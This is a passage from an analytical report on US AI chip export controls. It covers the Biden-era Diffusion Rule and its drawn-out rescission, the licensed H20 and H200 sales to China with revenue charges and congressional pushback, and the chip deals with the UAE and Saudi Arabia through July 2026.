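Companies from the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which covered data centres in a particular country. By 2027 a company with this status could have the equivalent of 320,000 H100s there, more than six times the default allocation for the whole country. BIS openly set the default low to push companies to apply. A middle-tier company also needed its government to have an arrangement with Washington, and could lose its status if either government ended that arrangement.

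"Universal" status was only for companies from top-tier countries, such as the big American cloud providers. It let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier with a single authorisation. But a company with this status could install no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one lower-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

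Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s. The rule would have let it put at most 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 in middle-tier countries and at most 70,000 in Poland. Because 70,000 is more than Poland's entire default allocation, the rule would have made it easier for a large American provider to expand in Poland than for a Polish competitor without national status.

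Companies with either status had to meet a long list of security conditions in a supplement to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations. Their security had to match the standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and they had to hire an outside assessor to confirm this every year. Rooms with servers could have no windows. Data centres needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. Companies could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces, and they had to report to BIS twice a year where their chips were.

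### The control on model weights

The rule also applied to model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's involvement and can more easily remove its safeguards against dangerous requests. The thief can also make unlimited copies of the weights, which isn't possible with a diverted chip.

BIS required a licence to export the weights of "closed" models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It would normally refuse licences for exports outside the top tier. Companies from the top tier could still store weights in their own middle-tier data centres without a licence if they met some of the security conditions, including keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave through each connection, so that a thief could not copy them quickly.

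BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights. If a company in Switzerland trained a large closed model on chips subject to US export controls, the model's weights also came under US export law. This went well beyond controlling foreign-made chips, because the American technology was in the hardware used to train the model, not in the model.

The control exempted any model whose weights its developer had published. BIS thought that open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. An American developer could therefore publish a model's weights to the whole world without a licence, but needed one to send them privately to a company in Warsaw. The rule also let people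 in every country use even the most advanced models over the internet, because doing so did not require the weights.

### Security and industrial aims

Many of the rule's provisions served ordinary security purposes. The certificates, shipping plans, twice-yearly chip counts and staff vetting made diversion harder, and the limits on data flows made weights harder to steal. BIS had evidence of the problem, since press reports had identified Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. It had already required licences for such subsidiaries in 2023, but a worldwide licence requirement would also have let it see who was buying large numbers of chips in countries where it had little information.

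The limit on how much computing power American companies could move abroad is harder to explain this way. BIS gave no reason for the 50 per cent limit in its account of the rule, though it did write that exports carry some risk of theft even when they go to a vetted company in an allied country. But an American company that built data centres only at home and in allied countries could use the general exemption for the top tier, which had no such limit. The limit applied only if the company wanted universal status, which was attractive mainly because it also let the company build in places like Poland and India. BIS was in effect offering easier access to those countries in return for a promise to keep half of a company's computing power at home, which does little to stop chips in those countries from reaching China.

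*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the American law firm Jenner & Block, says one purpose of the rule was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. BIS could defend this purpose under ECRA's passage on technological leadership. A government might also want the largest clusters to be where its own police and courts can protect them. The 25 and 7 per cent limits fit that argument better than the 50 per cent limit, because they reduced what the United States stood to lose if one middle-tier government seized a data centre. The security conditions also addressed that danger.

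The country caps limited how many chips someone could divert, and they also gave Washington leverage. BIS wrote that the risk varies between countries, but it gave every middle-tier country, including Switzerland, the same default allocation regardless of size or risk, so the caps make more sense as leverage. A government could double its country's allocation by promising to protect the chips, and companies could get far more by accepting inspections and security standards. These conditions were directly related to the danger Washington had described, unlike in the ethane case, where it wanted rare earths.

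However, BIS limited even companies that met every security condition. It set the allocations for national status about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A careful Israeli company with no links to China would have stayed about a year behind the leading American developers. Sullivan had wanted a large lead over competitors, and the rule would also have given the United States one over friendly countries. BIS's best defence was that it hoped to study each generation of models before the next one spread. That is a reason to slow all developers, but the rule did nothing to slow those in the United States.

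One condition for vetted companies was also partly commercial. They had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Chinese networking equipment could plausibly help a spy, but having some Huawei chips does not make a data centre much more likely to lose its Nvidia chips. The condition did give large buyers a reason to choose American chips.

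### Objections from allies and companies

The European Commission objected on the day the administration announced the rule. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the United States should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk, and that letting all EU countries buy chips without limits was in America's interest. American companies also objected on economic grounds. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, had warned shortly before the rule came out that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors.

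Nvidia also opposed the rule (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the rule would control technology already in gaming computers and do nothing for American security. The complaint about gaming was mostly wrong, because BIS had extended a licence exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go to any country outside the bottom tier.

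Microsoft was less hostile and was well placed to get universal status. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the caps on middle-tier countries, naming Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel. Smith worried that customers there would doubt whether American companies could supply them and would turn to China. This was the most useful of the companies' objections because it treated the security standards and the country caps separately. If diversion and theft were the problem, strict standards for each data centre might have been enough without a cap for each country.

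The Biden administration replied that the caps would affect few buyers, because the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. That may well have been true of the number of orders, but a few very large orders account for much of the computing power, and Poland or India would need orders of that size to build a major AI industry.

The companies overstated the short-term threat from Chinese competition. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. Middle-tier buyers could not have switched to Chinese chips in large numbers, at least at first. The long-term risk was more serious, because a cap on computing power would have given many governments a reason to build up their own industries, as the satellite controls had.

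### The rescission

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. In another statement, quoted by Jenner & Block, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler rule" to replace it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concludes that BIS seemed to accept the critics' argument that the rule was too broad and would let competitors fill the gap.

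Both administrations said they were protecting American leadership in AI. Biden's officials tried to do this by keeping the most powerful clusters in the United States and allied countries, while Trump's preferred that the rest of the world build on American chips. They agreed about Huawei, however. On the day BIS dropped the rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov. The administration also announced large chip deals with Gulf states that week.

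The announcement did not repeal the rule. According to one version of the press release, the department had "announced" a rescission, and according to another, it had "initiated" one. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into it. The Commerce Department told the GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued that May, found that a blanket policy of not enforcing a rule is itself a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it takes effect.

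This left exporters unsure which parts of the regulations still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations abroad into a different section, and companies asked whether that requirement had lapsed along with the rest. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that a year after the announcement, BIS confirmed the requirement was still in force. BIS also kept using the Diffusion Rule's legal text. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) shows that in July 2026 BIS named buyers in the United Arab Emirates that could receive chips without a licence under the paragraph that had created the worldwide licence requirement.

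A replacement rule reached the White House for review in February 2026, but BIS withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS published the rescission of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing it, as part of a rule on remote access to chips. The press release for that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the rescission.

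### What stayed in place

The November rule removed the country allocations, the special status for data centres and the control on model weights. But it kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). One is an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the other, which matters much more, is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

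The Diffusion Rule had extended that rule from a limited set of destinations to the whole world. A Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip bound for Warsaw therefore still falls under American export law, even if the seller does not currently need a licence. BIS already has jurisdiction over the chip, so it could require a licence just by changing its licensing rules.

BIS could make that change quickly because it issued the Diffusion Rule under ECRA, which lets it impose export controls without first publishing a proposal or asking for comments. Congress has not narrowed that power since. In its stated objections, the Trump administration criticized the policy but did not dispute BIS's authority to adopt it.

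## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

In April 2025, a month before it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. Three months later it reversed that decision, and in August it asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, in return for 25 per cent. The administration made these decisions while it was negotiating with China over tariffs and rare earths. By the end of 2026 Congress was close to removing the administration's power to make some of them.

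### The H20 in the trade talks

BIS imposed the H20 requirement in a private letter to Nvidia. The company told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a danger BIS had also cited in 2022. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and orders. China had restricted rare earth exports a few days before the letter, but there is no public evidence that one decision led to the other.

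Chip controls became part of the trade dispute in May. As the United States and China agreed in Geneva to lower tariffs and ease the rare earth restrictions, the Commerce Department warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Just Security, the Chinese government was furious and argued that the warning had undermined the truce. It is unclear whether the American negotiators knew the warning was coming. If they did not, it was an ordinary control issued at a bad time.

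The restrictions that followed in late May were more clearly bargaining moves. Along with ethane, BIS restricted the software that engineers use to design chips, a market that American companies dominate. The security case for this was much stronger than for the ethane control, since Chinese companies would struggle to design advanced processors without the software. But BIS dropped the restriction in early July, after China had promised in London to resume regular exports of critical minerals, a concession that did not reduce any security risk the software posed.

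In mid-July Nvidia said the government would grant licences for the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". Chinese officials said Washington had acted on its own and China had not asked for the change. Both governments had reasons to mislead, because Washington wanted to show that it had won something and Beijing did not want to appear to need the chips. Even so, two cabinet members were describing the control as something to trade away, three months after the government had justified it by citing the danger of supercomputers.

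### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

That summer the administration reportedly froze new export controls to avoid upsetting the talks. The freeze ended on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. This served a security purpose, since a listed company could otherwise set up a subsidiary to buy what the company itself could not.

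On 9 October China extended its rare earth controls to goods made in other countries, much as the United States does with chips. According to Just Security, this was probably partly a response to the Affiliates Rule. The next day Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, China suspended its new controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. No one had suggested that the subsidiaries of listed companies had become less of a risk. Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress, reports that by July 2026 BIS had gone eight months without adding to the Entity List. Critics in both parties took this as a sign that trade diplomacy had taken priority over enforcement. The freeze attracted less attention than the chip sales, perhaps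 because it was an absence of decisions.

Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that, around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" to China. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history and that President Biden had let critical technologies flow abroad. Schumer's claim is also historically doubtful, because presidents used satellite licences in the 1980s and 1990s to get promises from China about missiles. But those promises concerned a danger to American security. In 2025 Washington was mostly trying to end a trade dispute, although American weapons makers need rare earths too.

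### What the January 2026 rule allows

According to JD Supra (2026), a legal news service, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which BIS had banned from China in 2022, and has faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's.

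The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse applications for such chips, but now they would judge each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and met a new limit on how fast the processor can read its memory.

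| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 (Nvidia's Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's TPP is less than 1 per cent below the limit. BIS seems to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. In 2022 it set the limits first, and Nvidia designed chips that met them.

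An exporter must also meet several conditions. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips over the internet. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. These conditions address diversion and deception, both ordinary concerns of export control.

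Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. It may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 300,000 to China and Macau. BIS says these conditions are meant to keep China's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. The Biden administration also wanted to keep a lead, but the new policy allows China much more computing power than before.

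In 2022, BIS argued that because of military–civil fusion, it could not tell which civilian buyers would share chips with the army. The new rule is harder to reconcile with that argument because it relies on screening to tell those buyers apart, with much of the work left to the Chinese buyer. BIS did not explain why such screening had become possible.

BIS classified the rule as one whose "primary direct benefit is to improve national security", which exempted it from an order on cutting regulation. Trump described different benefits, saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

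### Is it legal to charge for a licence?

The 15 per cent arrangement of August 2025 was informal. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. AMD accepted the same terms for its own chip sales to China. The White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

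One of the arrangement's two legal obstacles was ECRA's ban on fees in connection with a licence application. The government could argue that it was charging for the licence itself, which the ban does not mention, or that the companies had volunteered the money. Neither argument is very convincing. If officials will not approve an application until a company agrees to pay, the payment is connected with how they consider it, and the company has little choice.

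The other obstacle was the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", which the Supreme Court has enforced strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which did not fairly match the exporter's use of the harbour. The Court would have allowed a genuine fee for a service, but a share of Nvidia's revenue is even less related to the cost of reviewing a licence application.

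For the H20, the government could argue that a chip shipped straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China is not "exported from any State". No court has settled the question, partly because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

The administration collects its 25 per cent on the H200 as an import tax, which avoids both obstacles, at least on paper. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to ship the same chip to China from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore has to bring its H200s from Taiwan to the United States, where they undergo the required testing, before it can sell them to China. In January Trump also raised the tariff on chips that meet the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis'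 *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The government thus collects its share when the chips enter the United States, and BIS charges nothing for the licence.

A court might still consider what the tariff does in practice. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds that refund. It exempts chips for American data centres, so chips bound for China are a main target. Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security, but H200s that pass through an American laboratory on their way to China don't take business from American factories.

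Just Security suggests that Congress could amend ECRA to allow fees for processing licences, and notes that the State Department already charges arms exporters a registration fee. Such an amendment would solve only part of the problem, because Congress cannot authorise a tax on exports either. Even if the courts accepted the tariff, it would be unrelated to the danger that the controls were meant to address, since a Chinese weapons laboratory can do the same things with an H200 whether or not Nvidia has paid a quarter of its price to the Treasury.

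### The case for selling

The administration's main argument was that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which works only with Nvidia's chips. If Chinese companies could not buy those chips, it argued, their engineers would learn to use Huawei's, and their work would make Huawei's software better and easier to sell abroad. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the same point in a January 2026 press release, saying that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

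Officials also argued that the risk was small because the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That describes the H20 better than the H200, which was only one generation behind Blackwell, the most advanced line Nvidia was selling when the policy began.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. But they all warned that more American chips could greatly help China's AI industry and armed forces. If they were right that China was well behind, the United States had less need to hold Huawei back by selling China good chips.

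The argument about dependence also assumes that American chips would replace Chinese ones. If Chinese companies wanted far more chips than the 200,000 or fewer that Kessler expected from Huawei in 2025, they would probably have bought everything Huawei could make and the H200s too. American sales would then have increased China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales, at least until Huawei could make many more chips. The sales could still have affected software in the longer term, because engineers with a choice would probably have kept using CUDA.

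### What China bought

The Chinese government did not want its companies to become dependent on Nvidia's chips. In the summer of 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October. In December, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 too (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

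American officials nevertheless approved many sales. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records, which the government normally keeps confidential. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. AMD could sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

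If all the approved chips were as fast as an H200, their combined computing power would have been more than seventeen times what the Diffusion Rule allowed Poland or Switzerland by default for three years. The US Department of War had designated some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies. The designation does not prove that the Chinese military would have used the chips, but approving sales to these companies was a clear change from 2022, when BIS restricted even ordinary civilian buyers.

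The records, dated 11 May 2026, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that a very small number of H200s had since gone to China, although BIS had approved about $10 billion in licences for the chip. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter and that the licences had attracted little interest. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that sellers had at first expected plenty of demand, so pressure from Beijing may explain the low sales better than a lack of interest among Chinese companies does. By December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under these licences. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company still made $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China.

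The policy raised little money for the Treasury because only a small part of the $10 billion of licensed sales took place. Even if all of them had, a 25 per cent charge would have raised about $2.5 billion, which the federal government spends in roughly three hours. Because so few of the sales took place, the H200 licences have also so far done little of the harm that critics feared.

Beijing's reluctance is some evidence for the administration's theory. China had few other sources of good AI chips, and it would hardly have discouraged purchases unless it thought they would slow its own chipmakers. But the reluctance also shows the theory's weakness, since a strategy of making China dependent works only if China is willing to buy the chips.

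### Congress tries to take back control

Some members of Congress had wanted to limit these sales before Trump approved the H200. The GAIN AI Act, championed by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, so it was partly an industrial measure. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill in December 2025. A month later, BIS included a similar condition in its H200 rule, requiring that exports not delay American orders. Unlike a requirement set by Congress, this was a condition BIS could waive or rewrite itself.

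On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would treat chips more like weapons by requiring the administration to notify Congress before allowing any chip at least as capable as the H20 to be sold to adversaries. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

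The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). Some of Trump's supporters saw the bill as an attack on his authority, and Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) notes that the policy had a prominent opponent in the White House. Most large AI companies and their suppliers, with the notable exception of Anthropic, lobbied against this and related bills.

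In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act into the 2027 defence bill. The Chip Security Act concerns tracking where chips go. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. The House passed its first version by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of Trump's war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By September, the defence bill had been delayed until after the November elections.

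On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the consent that the three chip measures needed. Shortly afterwards, he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that one of the main questions was why "our government let him" put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks reminded Huang how much Nvidia had spent fighting the GAIN AI Act.

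The House's final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Rules Committee, 2026), dated 8 December, includes all three measures. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Neither chamber had yet held its final vote.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, down from two years in the committee's version. During that time a president could not offer those chips in return for rare earths or anything else. The administration could still license advanced chips below that level, such as the H200, but Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. When Congress passes a resolution disapproving an arms sale, the president can veto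 it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the same procedure applies to chips, a president determined to sell H200s could usually do so, but would have to defend each sale in public first.

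## Chip licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the week BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced plans to sell the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia far more AI chips than the rule would have allowed. Both governments promised to invest in the United States. For about a year, the administration made chip licences depend partly on those investments. In July 2026, it let the UAE's government and a short list of companies buy the chips without licences.

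### G42's ties to China

American officials worried most about G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser, according to *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and some members of Congress feared that it would pass American technology to China's armed forces. G42 denied the allegations.

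Chips could also reach China without G42's help. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore.

In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It chose countries from lists it already had. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both on its list of countries that raised concerns about missile technology, and it applied the chip requirement to nearly every country on that list. Being on the list was therefore weak evidence that a country leaked chips to China.

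The Biden administration addressed the Chinese ties more directly the next year. Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology in the UAE if G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA. CEPA thinks this agreement inspired the Diffusion Rule, which also offered companies more chips if they accepted security conditions. In both cases, the government was bargaining over the danger that had led it to require a licence.

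### The deals of May 2025

Trump's agreements with the Gulf states were much larger. The United States would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*, a Reuters story in The Algemeiner. If all of them were B200s, one year's imports would have about 23 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule had allowed the UAE by default over three years. G42 would get 20 per cent, or 100,000 chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Most of the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE.

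Many of the chips would go to a new campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover ten square miles and use up to 5 gigawatts of power. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that it could support 2.5 million B200s. The National (2025) reported that this was more than any other AI project announced until then. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would need five years to fill it. G42 is building the campus, and its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle.

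The UAE had already promised in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. At $140 billion a year, the pledge equals about a quarter of the UAE's annual output, which is good reason to doubt that all the money will arrive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit described the AI agreement as supporting the pledge.

Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2025). Its AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Partners With a Saudi PIF Subsidiary to Build AI Factories* reported that Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years for data centres using up to 500 megawatts. The first 18,000 would be GB300s, which are related to the B200 but more advanced.

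### How matching investment worked

The AI agreement committed the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Officials also described this as a commitment to put a dollar into American AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spent at home.

A dollar-for-dollar match and a match by size could require different amounts of investment in the United States. The UAE planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the campus in 2026, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). If that phase cost $8 billion, a dollar-for-dollar match would bring $8 billion to the United States. If building in the United States cost a quarter more, that money would pay for only 160 megawatts, and matching the full 200 megawatts would require $10 billion.

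Neither version clearly required new projects. A UAE investor could "finance" a data centre that an American company would have built anyway. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, joined OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States in January 2025, four months before the agreement. If investments like that count towards the match, the headline figures overstate what the United States gained from it.

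Matching chips to investment also slowed the licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments in the United States before the chips shipped, and the Commerce Department issued no licences under the agreement until October 2025. The first licences were for American companies' projects in the UAE and excluded G42. Security reviews may have caused some of the delay, since parts of the government had objected to the deal on security grounds, but waiting for an investment plan did not reduce the risk that someone would divert the chips.

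A better argument for matching the size of the data centres was that it would keep the UAE from building up computing power without adding at least as much in the United States. The Diffusion Rule would similarly have made some American companies keep half of their computing power at home. On that view, the UAE's money helped preserve America's lead in AI. A dollar-for-dollar match is harder to defend this way because it measures spending rather than computing power. The administration later considered extending investment conditions to buyers around the world.

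### The approvals of November 2025

Microsoft had a UAE chip licence by early November, but The American Bazaar noted that the licence did not include G42. G42 got its approval on 19 November, the day after Trump hosted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia at the White House. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

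Each company's approval was equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, even if a GB300 were no faster than a B200. That was more than one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's default limit for a whole country, but small compared with the companies' plans. G42's approval was about a third of its reported share for one year. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and its approval covered about 6 per cent of them.

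The Commerce Department said the approvals would promote "American AI dominance". The Trump administration had given the same reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy". The United States had just signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia that linked easier chip exports to new Saudi investment, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news*.

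The first chips shipped under the agreement took another six months to arrive. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said they reached the country in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed most of the remaining licence requirements for the UAE's main buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took the UAE off two lists of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons. It also moved it into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies in Europe and Asia. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status.

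Joining that group would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips going to almost any buyer in the country. BIS kept the requirement but exempted the buyers on a new list. The list covers the following:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

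The government agencies and American companies can also use a licence exception that covers some military goods, satellites and other sensitive equipment. G42 and Core42 can receive only chips and related computing equipment under this exception. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. The rule doesn't specify what would make them American. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

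Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy Departments, which do have one in the ordinary licensing process.

BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer applications a year. But there is no limit on how many chips an approved buyer can import, so a single company could now receive hundreds of thousands without BIS reviewing the sale beforehand. In January, BIS had required companies selling chips to China to show that enough would be left for American customers, but it did not require this for these exports.

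### The reasons BIS gave

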